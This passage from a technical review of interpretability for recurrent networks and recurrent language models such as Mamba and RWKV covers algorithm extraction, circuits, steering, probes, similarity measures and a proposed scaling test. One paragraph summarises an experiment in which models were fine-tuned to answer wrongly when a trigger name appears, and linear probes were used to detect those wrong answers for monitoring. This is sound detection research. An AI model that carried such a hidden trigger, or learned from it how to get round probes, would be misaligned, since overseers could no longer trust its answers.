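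MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS's success rate of 52 per cent applies only to tasks that a network had learned perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues dropped the others from the benchmark.

Several of the tasks come in versions of increasing difficulty, which show where the method stops working:

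| Task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last $k$ numbers | $k=2$ to 7 | – |
| Parity of the last $k$ bits | $k=2$ and 3 | $k=4$ |
| Running sum modulo $m$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ to 8 |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Largest or smallest number so far | – | Both |

MIPS still worked when linear tasks, such as adding up recent numbers, required longer memory. On the other tasks, it failed after a small increase in difficulty, even though the larger versions of these tasks have much the same algorithm as the smaller ones.

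One reason may be the way MIPS assigns bits to clusters. For $b$ bits there are $2^b$ clusters, and MIPS tries all $(2^b)!$ possible assignments, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The coordinate changes in the second step are also limited, since the most powerful ones require a linear update rule.

Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to two other causes. Noise or nonlinearity can blur the clusters, so a few entries in the table of states are wrong and no short formula fits. Some networks also store information as continuous quantities, as in tasks where the network must output the most frequent number so far. They note that many of the failures were narrow and that better training or clustering might fix them.

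For binary addition, they also used formal verification to prove that the extracted program correctly adds numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network itself, which was tested on lists of fixed length and could still accumulate small errors in its hidden state on longer lists.

The largest network that MIPS needed had 81 hidden units, and 16 of the tasks needed only one, so width alone doesn't explain the method's difficulties. MIPS does not cover ARC's 16-unit network, which reads real numbers and sometimes makes errors. With real inputs, the hidden states need not form a finite set of clusters, and MIPS accepts only networks that are always right. A program that always found the second-largest number would describe the task but would not predict the trained network's errors.

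## From one layer to many layers and to modern recurrent language models

The networks ARC analyzed have a single recurrent layer. Recurrent language models stack dozens of layers, and each layer works differently from a plain recurrent network. Both differences affect what the three claims mean.

### Stacked depth and unrolled depth

The steps of an unrolled network all share their weights, but stacked layers have weights of their own. With two layers, the update rule becomes

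$$h^{(1)}_t=\varphi\left(W^{(1)}h^{(1)}_{t-1}+U^{(1)}x_t\right),\qquad h^{(2)}_t=\varphi\left(W^{(2)}h^{(2)}_{t-1}+U^{(2)}h^{(1)}_t\right).$$

One explanation of the recurrent matrix covers every step of an unrolled network, but in a stacked network each layer's recurrent matrix needs its own explanation, and so does the connecting matrix $U^{(2)}$.

Units in a middle layer are also harder to interpret. In a single-layer network, every hidden state receives an input directly, and the output matrix shows how each unit affects the answer. ARC could recognise the running maxima in its 16-unit network partly because the latest number appears in most of the units' formulas. In a stack of three or more plain layers, the middle layers have no direct link to the input or the output. Most modern models reduce this problem with a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its result,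 which gives each layer a direct path to the output.

A stack can also divide the same job between its layers in several ways. Consider two linear layers. The first has two units, which hold the latest input and the one before it. The second has one unit, which adds whatever it receives to a running total. Two weights connect the layers, and the table shows what happens when the inputs are 2, 5 and 3:

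| Connecting weights | Second layer receives | Running total | The network computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 5, 3 | 2, 7, 10 | The sum of all inputs |
| (0, 1) | 0, 2, 5 | 0, 2, 7 | The sum of all inputs except the latest |
| (1, −1) | 2, 3, −2 | 2, 5, 3 | A copy of the latest input |

Both layers of the last network have a memory, but the output depends only on the latest input, because each input is added to the total at one step and cancelled at the next. All three networks have the same first-layer hidden states and the same two recurrent matrices, both of rank one. A correct low-rank description of each layer therefore fits all three networks, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

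### Gates and diagonal updates

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state $h$ and a memory $c$:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and how much of the result to pass on. The network computes all four from the current input and the previous hidden state, using a separate recurrent matrix for each.

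Mamba is a state-space model whose linear rule changes with the input. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, write the update in a form equivalent to

$$s_{t+1}=A_t\,s_t+B_t\,u_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,s_t,\qquad A_t=\bar A^{\,\Delta_t}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input to the layer and $s_t$ is its state. $\bar A$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1 when the memory fades. The model computes the number $\Delta_t$ from the current token. If a diagonal entry of $\bar A$ is 0.9, the corresponding entry of the state keeps 99 per cent of its old value when $\Delta_t$ is 0.1 and 35 per cent when $\Delta_t$ is 10. A token with a large $\Delta_t$ therefore overwrites much of the earlier state.

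RWKV, another recurrent language model design, alternates between two kinds of block. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) describes one as carrying information between tokens and the other as playing a role like that of a transformer's feedforward layer. The state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5. Mamba and RWKV both restrict the recurrence so that training can process all the tokens in a text in parallel.

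Because of this restriction, Mamba has to mix its units outside the recurrence, largely between layers. A plain network's recurrent matrix mixes the units at every step, whereas each entry of Mamba's state can only fade and receive new input. The three-unit ring that counts modulo 3 could not run on such an update, because a diagonal matrix can't pass a value from one unit to another.

Of the three claims, factor structure is the easiest to state for these models because it requires only a vector of activity. Shai and colleagues tested it on LSTMs. But a deep model has many such vectors. Each Mamba layer has one state for the update above and another for its short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the last few tokens. The residual stream could also be tested. A factor could have its own subspace in one of these vectors but not in the others.

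The claim of few inner products needs rewording. In an LSTM, all four recurrent matrices could have low rank, but the memory $c$ is carried to the next step entry by entry, without passing through any of them. In Mamba, the claim fails by construction because the recurrent matrix is diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal, so it has full rank however simple the model's behaviour is.

Endy and colleagues ranked Mamba's channels by how slowly they fade, then blocked information about a sentence's subject from reaching the last word. Blocking only the slowest third of the channels had much the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. The slow channels resemble the slow directions in the sentiment networks, but there are many more of them, about 1,700 per layer in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba-1.

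Analytic construction makes sense for any architecture, but a formula for one may not work for another. Nandakumar and colleagues' n-gram construction needs a matrix $A$ with $A^n=0$, and the only diagonal matrix with this property is the zero matrix, which keeps no memory of earlier inputs. However, a diagonal update should make the strong reading easier to test in one respect. If each entry of the state decays at a different rate, the update fixes the state's coordinates except for their order and scale, so researchers could compare a formula's weights with trained ones almost directly.

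### Methods that work on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues tested whether three methods developed for transformers also work on recurrent language models. They tested all three on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, and only one of them, steering, on a 7-billion-parameter RWKV version 5 model.

The steering method takes pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts the average activity for one group from the average for the other. Adding multiples of this difference to the residual stream should make the behaviour more or less likely. Across seven behaviours, steering changed Mamba's probability of showing a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.2 for BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed in either model. For some behaviours RWKV responded less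 than the transformer Llama 2, but its responses were more consistent.

Researchers can also steer recurrent models through their state. Paulo and colleagues added a difference vector to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, and the model generated a story in French about dogs. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

The second method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map plus a constant for each layer to estimate the model's final prediction from that layer's activity. Paulo and colleagues ran it on three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. At every layer, it gave better predictions than applying the model's own output layer to the activity, and the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the lens mostly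 returned the current input token, because these models use the same table to encode input tokens and to score output tokens.

For the third method, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name Bob and correctly when it contained Alice. They trained linear classifiers to recognise correct answers from the models' activity on easy Alice questions, then tested them on hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. A simpler classifier based on differences between averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. They also used unusual activity to distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions, which worked slightly less well on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

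These results are useful for monitoring recurrent models, but they are weaker than evidence that a structural finding still holds, because the methods assume little about the model. Steering needs a behaviour that shifts average activity in some direction, and the tuned lens needs a residual stream. A linear classifier could read the previous input from the first layer of all three toy networks above, although the networks compute different things. None of the methods depends on the rank of a recurrent matrix or on whether subspaces are orthogonal.

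Circuits in different models can also have similar activity but different functions. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits in Mamba and transformers and reports a similarity of 0.78 for activity but only 0.23 for function. Paulo and colleagues left circuits to future work.

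### The same recall task, divided differently

Early circuit work on Mamba was partial. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) covers one 370-million-parameter model and one task, choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures on associative recall. In this task, the model reads key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then a key such as "C", and has to answer with its value, "3". The models were shallow, with widths of 16 to 256, and each sequence contained 32 pairs.

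To locate the two steps, Arora and colleagues corrupted the relevant key, which spoiled the answer. They then restored the original activity at one position in the sequence, at the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value repairs the answer, the first layer must already have copied the key there. If restoring it at the query does so, the first layer has already completed the retrieval. At width 256, the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, was:

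| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

The transformer divides the task between two layers, while Mamba completes it in the first. At width 32, however, the best Mamba model performed retrieval in the second layer. Arora and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each width, so width may not be the cause, but the architecture alone clearly doesn't determine how the layers divide the task.

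Further tests showed that Mamba's single layer worked in two steps. The short convolution moved information about a key to a nearby position, and the state-space part retrieved the value. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task with tree-structured data, where a key and its value need not be neighbours. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, and it then used two layers, as a transformer does.

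### Retrieval in models with seven to eight billion parameters

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied retrieval in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the model must give the letter of the right answer. They found two kinds of head (heads are parallel units that move information between tokens). A gather head summarises each answer option at the option's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then compares the summaries and picks the right one.

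Results from Llama-3.1-8B, the transformer in the study, show why analysing one layer at a time can be misleading. Bick and colleagues removed the model's later layers and kept only selected heads in the last two remaining layers. The model scored 66.3 per cent with one gather head and one aggregate head, 25.6 per cent with only the gather head, 24.4 per cent with only the aggregate head, and 25.6 per cent with neither. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so either head appears to do nothing when added without the other.

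The recurrent models used the same two stages less efficiently. A single aggregate head was enough to reach 98 per cent of the reduced Llama's score. Llamba-8B, which uses the Mamba-2 design, needed two heads to reach 95 per cent of its reduced model's score, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses Mamba-1, needed four to reach 86 per cent. The recurrent models' aggregate heads picked up the right summary tokens but also some of the neighbouring ones.

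Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence than Llamba that recurrent models develop this mechanism on their own, because Llamba learned by imitating Llama and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applies the finding to model design. It identifies the important heads by measuring how much performance drops when a head is disabled.

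Bick and colleagues dispute the conclusion that transformers and state-space models retrieve information differently, which they attribute to the use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. They warn that such setups can reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to language models. Arora and colleagues' results conflict with this less than they first appear to, since their small Mamba models also linked first and retrieved afterwards, and under some conditions spread these steps over two layers. The two-step description seems to hold from models of width 16 or 32 up to models with 7 billion parameters, but the location of the steps seems to change, and anyone who wants to edit or monitor the circuit needs to know that location.

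### What changes as Mamba grows

Models of the same family at several sizes give a cleaner comparison. Endy and colleagues used 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music, and blocked the flow of information from selected words to the last word across nine layers at a time. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, blocking information from the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, as it does in transformers. The words that express the relation ("is owned by") mattered in late layers in Mamba but in early layers in GPT-2. These patterns were similar at all sizes, although blocking impaired the smallest models much more, probably because nine layers are 37.5 per cent of their depth.

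Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found more change with model size. They studied the high values of $\Delta_t$ that Mamba produces at boundary tokens, such as the marker that begins a text. In Mamba-1, they silenced the channels that respond specifically to this marker and measured the loss, in nats, on the next eight tokens. An increase of one nat divides the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

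| Mamba-1 model | Increase in loss, all layers silenced | First layer only | First layer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | 3.97 nats | 1.81 nats | 46% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 1.87 nats | 0.25 nats | 13% |

The claim that the first layer handles the start of a text is roughly right for the small model but wrong for the large one.

Mamba-2 raises a different problem, because its channels share one $\Delta_t$ per head. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and Zhang selected 254 heads that respond specifically to the start marker. They selected a second set by overall activation strength, and the two sets shared only 13 heads. Silencing the first set increased the loss after the start marker by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did, and silencing the second set increased it by 2.40 nats more.

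The 13 shared heads explain only part of this. Without them, the first set still increased the loss by 0.82 nats, while the second had practically no effect. When Jiang and Zhang measured the prediction of line breaks instead, both sets still had an effect without the shared heads (6.58 and 1.68 nats). An important set of heads may therefore be only one of several, and which heads matter depends on the behaviour measured.

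The heads in the first set also mostly did not act through the signal used to identify them. In the two larger Mamba-2 models, disturbing the input-dependent part of $\Delta_t$ in those heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Unit-by-unit explanations like ARC's depend on finding the particular units that do a job, so this result is a reason for caution when trying to extend them.

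### Chunks in small and large networks

Few studies apply the same idea to a small recurrent network and to a large language model. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues do so in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) and in a longer study, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025). They look for chunks, which are patterns of activity that recur whenever the same thing appears in the input.

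A network with 12 hidden units was trained to predict letters in sequences where ABCD recurs among many Es. Sorting each unit's activity into a few levels turned every hidden state into a string of 12 digits. A lookup table from strings to letters then identified the input perfectly on test data. In the published sample of the table, A, B, C and D have one string each and E has 12, presumably because the network distinguishes Es in different contexts. Replacing one hidden state with another changed the predicted letter as expected. Networks with 24 and 48 units showed similar patterns.

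This method does not extend to large models. Twelve units with five levels each allow about 244 million strings. Each layer of LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 units, so the same string would almost never occur twice. For large models, Wu and colleagues instead averaged each unit's activity over all occurrences of a word and kept the units that stayed close to their average. They then checked whether new activity fell within the same range.

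This averaging method also worked on the small networks, on RWKV with 169 million parameters and on Mamba with 130 million. In LLaMA-3, it detected words such as "cheese" with few false alarms, and setting the selected units to their averages pushed the generated text towards the word's topic. The method was less reliable for prepositions, whose representation probably depends more on context.

The common finding is rather weak, however. A hidden state is a function of the input, so a repeated input will produce similar activity in almost any network. Wu and colleagues even found more regularity in untrained small networks than in trained ones. The update rule they give for the small networks also contains no nonlinear function, so these networks are simpler than most recurrent networks in this field. The change from strings to averages also matters, because the lookup table covered every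 state of the small network, while the averages cover only selected words in the large one.

### Two comparisons from transformers

Transformers offer clearer examples of mechanisms that researchers found in small networks and then looked for in large ones. One example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If "A 2" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head makes "2" more likely. The standard version takes two layers. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the second searches for a mark that matches the current token.

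*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which such circuits recur across models and scales, though their description has had to broaden. Transformers used the same mechanism to link non-adjacent tokens in Arora and colleagues' tree-structured task. Bick and colleagues argue that heads first described in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla as choosing answer letters are part of a more general retrieval mechanism.

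The other example is addition with sines and cosines, which the recurrent modular-addition network also uses. Researchers first worked it out in small transformers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then looked for it in three language models with roughly 6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that these models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line, and use it to add. The straight line is new, and a model needs it to represent a number's size because ordinary sums don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not determine exactly how the models combine two helices into one.

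Both cases show that a mechanism from a small network can persist in recognisable form in a model thousands of times larger. They are weaker evidence about recurrent networks, because attention gives a transformer direct access to any earlier token, while a recurrent network must store what it needs in a fixed-size state. The standard induction head also needs two layers, so it is not a finding about single-layer networks. Both cases are also well-known successes, and estimating how often small-network findings hold in large models would require also counting the mechanisms that researchers looked for there and did not find.

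## How to test a claim beyond small hidden sizes

Studies of models as large as Mamba rely mostly on experiments with the model's activity, because reading weights one by one is practical only in very small networks. At one minute per recurrent weight, reading a network of width 16 would take about four hours, and reading one of width 1,024 would take almost nine working years.

### Identical networks with different weights

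Weights are also hard to compare between networks, because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the units doesn't change the function, so a network of width $d$ has $d!$ equivalent versions. That is about 21 trillion for 16 units and a number with 2,640 digits for 1,024 units.

In ReLU networks, we can also rescale each unit. Suppose we multiply the first unit's value by 10 in ARC's hand-written two-unit network and adjust the weights around it to compensate. The recurrent matrix changes as follows:

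$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\0.1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network gives the same answers as before. The matrix still has rank one and eigenvalues 0 and −2, but its only non-zero singular value has risen from 2 to 10.1.

Rescaling can change the effective dimension too. If two uncorrelated units have equal variance, two components are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total variance. Multiplying one unit by 10 makes that unit alone account for 99 per cent. Tanh units allow only a change of sign, which affects neither figure. Comparisons of ReLU networks should therefore use quantities that rescaling doesn't change, such as accuracy, eigenvalues or the effect of an intervention on the output.

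Natural data are also harder to test on, because nobody has a list of their factors to check a result against. If a search for factors in a language model fails, either the model doesn't factor its data or the researchers looked for the wrong factors.

### What else changes when a network gets wider

Researchers often widen a network without changing the task. A network that remembers three bits needs about three dimensions at any width, which is 19 per cent of the hidden state at width 16 and 0.3 per cent at width 1,024. This fall in percentage does not show how the network would handle more bits. The range of widths can also be narrow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* covers networks of 50, 150 and 200 units, and analyses the mechanism mainly at 150 because wider networks performed only slightly better. Its evidence that the mechanism is general comes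 from varying the process the networks imitate.

Width also affects how much a network changes its hidden activity during training. Suppose the output is $\sum_i a_ih_i$ and training has to change it by 1 through the hidden units alone. Under the usual scaling, each output weight $a_i$ is about $\pm1/\sqrt d$. If every $h_i$ moves by $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the output changes by

$$d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\cdot\delta=\sqrt d\,\delta,$$

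so $\delta=1/\sqrt d$ is enough. This is 0.25 at width 16 and 0.03 at width 1,024. The wide network can learn the task while its hidden activity stays close to its random starting point. With output weights of about $1/d$, as in Bauer and colleagues' networks, the required change is 1 at every width.

Comparing networks of different widths without adjusting the scale of their weights and learning rates mixes the effect of width with the effect of weaker feature learning, meaning smaller changes to the hidden activity. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, separate the two using maximum update parameterisation, which scales the weights and learning rate with width so that a single setting, $\gamma$, controls the strength of feature learning. They warn that without such a correction, wider networks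 can end up with more varied dynamics. Tuning the learning rate separately for each width doesn't solve the problem, because hidden activity can change by very different amounts in two equally accurate networks.

The choice of variance threshold can also create or hide growth. Suppose ten components share 94 per cent of the variance equally at every width, and the remaining 6 per cent is spread evenly over all other directions.

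| Width | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 11 |
| 64 | 10 | 19 |
| 256 | 10 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 179 |

The measured dimension stays constant as width increases at one variance threshold but grows almost in proportion to width at the other. The participation ratio stays at about 11. A weak background might explain part of the longer tail that Shai and colleagues saw in wider recurrent networks. Publishing the whole variance curve avoids reliance on a single threshold, and removing the tail from the hidden state would show whether the network uses it.

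Small samples have the opposite effect and make wide networks look simpler than they are. For independent samples of roughly Gaussian activity, the measured participation ratio is related to the true one, $D$, and the number of samples, $N$, by

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1D+\frac1N.$$

If activity fills all the available dimensions evenly, the dimensionality estimated from 1,000 samples is 15.7 at width 16, which is nearly right, but only about 506 at width 1,024. Successive hidden states resemble each other, so 1,000 states from ten long sequences are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent samples. For Wang's single-layer language model, the error would be small if the 16,000 states were independent, since correcting it would raise the measured 398 to about 408.

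The last problem is analysing only one trained network. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) also describes varied dynamics in larger networks, with 500 units, that had all learned the same simple task.

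Some features recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for one task, but in most runs the units that produced the theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the rest. Only repeated training can distinguish such features from those that appear by chance in one run. If one run in ten produces a different mechanism, five seeds will miss it 59 per cent of the time, 20 seeds 12 per cent and 50 seeds 0.5 per cent.

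### When a map can match anything

Interventions are usually stronger evidence than decoders, but they also depend on how researchers map hidden states to an algorithm's variables. For example, a network might receive two pairs of items and have to report whether the pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. A natural algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables, each recording whether one pair matches.

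To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers train an invertible map that converts the hidden state into new coordinates, with some coordinates assigned to each variable. They run the network on one input, replace one variable's coordinates with those from another input, convert the result back into a hidden state and run the network to the end. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give.

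Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, a perfect match exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the task. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If different inputs always produce different hidden states, each hidden state identifies its input.
2. A flexible enough map can use the hidden state like an entry in a lookup table and write down the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input.
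3. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates into any unused hidden state that leads the network to the required answer.

The map itself computes the algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network does. The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task and has enough units and layers for the algorithm's variables.

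In experiments, matches appeared even without the last condition. A flexible map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained three-layer feedforward network with 16 units per layer. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing which of two names completes a sentence, and found perfect matches for untrained models of every size. The method could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

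In the 16-unit network, matching became easier as the swap covered more coordinates and as the hidden size of the map, not the network, increased. The untrained Pythia models all matched perfectly, so they can't show whether matching gets easier in wider networks.

A linear decoder has one weight per hidden unit plus a constant, so at width 1,024 it can fit any yes-or-no labels for 1,000 hidden states in general position, even random ones. At width 16, it would get many random labels wrong. Researchers who use the same 1,000 examples at both widths might therefore conclude that the wide network represents more variables even if it doesn't.

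Networks that discard information are harder to match with arbitrary algorithms. ARC's hand-written network ends in the same state, (0, 2), for the inputs 3 and 1 as for 4 and 2, because it keeps only the difference between the two numbers. No map can recover the first number from that state. The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different hidden states, which is false for this network and may be false for other small networks that keep only the information the task requires.

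### Controls for the network, the map and the data

An untrained network of the same width and design is the most direct control. It should go through the same analysis, with the same samples and kind of map, because only the improvement over this baseline can reflect training. Shuffling the labels tests how much the map can memorise. For claims about rank, shuffling the entries of the trained recurrent matrix keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, which can show whether a few very large weights alone make the matrix look low-rank.

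The map also needs a limit that doesn't loosen as the network grows. A full linear map plus a constant has $d^2+d$ adjustable numbers. The identity plus a rank-$r$ correction and a constant has $2dr+d$. With $r=16$ at width 1,024, that is 33,792 numbers instead of 1,049,600. ARC's surprise accounting would count these numbers as part of the explanation.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of limit on transformers, using maps like those of the tuned lens. In GPT-2 Small, a map trained at rank 64 came within 7 per cent of the full map's error at the final layer. Cutting a trained full map down to rank 64 increased the error by 54 per cent, and projecting the full map onto 64 random directions increased the error more than tenfold.

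The random projection shows that the choice of directions matters as well as their number. A rank-384 map did slightly better than the full one, but Pettyjohn and colleagues did not count this as an improvement because the difference was within the variation between seeds.

Researchers who restrict the map to linear functions assume that the network encodes its variables linearly. If it doesn't, the test can miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a map that is too simple and one that is too powerful. In their language-model experiments, the linear map's accuracy followed the model's own progress during training more closely than the flexible map's did. However, the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

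Testing the map on held-out inputs is a further check if they differ enough from the inputs used to fit it. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with only new names. A random split would not have revealed this failure. For recurrent networks, suitable held-out inputs include longer sequences and new combinations of the factors' symbols.

### How similar independently trained networks are

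A description of a small network is more likely to hold in a large one if it at least holds in other networks of the same small size. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They varied the architecture, the nonlinear function, the width (64, 128 or 256) and the penalty on weight size, with 30 seeds for each combination.

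They first compared geometry, with a method that keeps about 95 per cent of the variance and finds linear combinations of units that correlate between two networks. Geometry differed systematically between architectures and between tanh and ReLU networks. On one task, untrained networks could resemble trained ones more closely than trained tanh and ReLU networks resembled each other.

The dynamics were more alike across architectures. In the three-bit memory task, networks of every architecture had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits. The researchers graphed which fixed points each network's activity could move between, and the graphs were very similar. In the context-dependent integration task, all the architectures added up evidence in much the same way, but plain networks used one slow direction and gated networks used several.

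These comparisons required networks to have equal numbers of fixed points, so in the memory task the researchers discarded those with a different number, less than 10 per cent of the total. Fixed-point analysis can also miss the mechanism entirely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, activity settled at a single point without input, but moved around closed orbits when the network received the random input it needed for the task.

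Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) compares how activity moves without looking for fixed points. As *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes the procedure, researchers reduce the hidden states to their leading principal components, combine each state with earlier ones, and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next combined state. The distance between two networks is

$$\min_C\left\|A_1-C A_2C^{-1}\right\|_F,$$

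where $C$ is any rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the hidden states of two networks move around identical circles, one by 10 degrees per step and the other by 40. Their geometry is the same, but with these two rotations as $A_1$ and $A_2$, the distance is 0.73.

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) found dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) more robust to noise than two geometric measures on test cases with known structure. The computation DSA requires is a drawback for large comparisons, since 50 networks make 1,225 pairs. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) proposes a version that requires less computation. Because the pairs share networks, error bars that treat the 1,225 distances as independent will be too small.

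Huang and colleagues applied DSA to 3,400 plain tanh networks, with 50 seeds per condition. They stopped training at a fixed loss for each task so that differences in accuracy would not explain differences in mechanism. They also compared the networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible, and measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials or delays twice as long as in training.

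| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network, same feature learning | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The result for width comes from networks of 64 to 256 units on all four tasks, and from a finer series of 32 to 512 units on the three-bit memory task. This is an encouraging sign that findings may extend to wider networks, although the tasks were simple.

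The apparent agreement in weights may partly reflect how distance was measured. To compare widths, Huang and colleagues divided the distance between two recurrent matrices by the number of weights, $d^2$. If the weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, two unrelated random matrices are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, ignoring the small reduction from reordering. Dividing by $d^2$ gives about $\sqrt2\,d^{-3/2}$, which falls by a factor of eight between widths 64 and 256. If the recorded weights leave out the scheme's separate factor of $1/d$, it still falls by a factor of two. Comparing each distance with that between random matrices of the same width would remove this effect.

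A test of scaling has to compare networks across widths as well as within each width. Networks of 512 units could all converge on one mechanism while networks of 32 units use another, so agreement among wide networks doesn't show that they work like narrow ones.

Agreement between seeds also does not prove that the task requires the shared mechanism. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) argues that ordinary training tends towards the simplest solution, so many networks learn effectively the same one even though others exist. If so, changing the training method could change the mechanism at any width.

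### A proposed test from width 16 to 1,024

No one has run the experiment proposed below. It uses plain single-layer tanh networks and two tasks with known structure.

In the prediction task, the network reads tokens produced by two to five independent copies of Mess3, the three-state process that Shai and colleagues used. The number of copies sets the difficulty. Even at width 16, the network has more dimensions than a factored representation needs in every version of the task.

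| Copies of Mess3 | Factored dimensions | Joint dimensions | Narrowest tested width with room for the joint representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 96 |
| 5 | 10 | 242 | 256 |

The second task is Karuvally and colleagues' repetition task, chosen because it comes with a formula for the recurrent matrix. The network reads a series of four to seven vectors, each with two entries of +1 or −1, and then repeats the series. The formula needs 8 to 14 dimensions, which again fit at every width.

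The steps are:

1. Choose widths of 16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 96, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, with 20 seeds for each width and difficulty.
2. Use maximum update parameterisation at two strengths of feature learning, and check that hidden activity changes by similar amounts at every width.
3. Stop training at the same loss on new data, and report how many networks never reach it.
4. Take each hidden state for analysis from a separate sequence, and double the sample until the results stop changing.
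5. Fit a law $y=ad^b$ to each measurement at widths up to 128, separately for each difficulty. Publish its predictions, with a range based on the variation between seeds, before analysing the wider networks.
6. Compare the predictions with the results at widths 256, 512 and 1,024.

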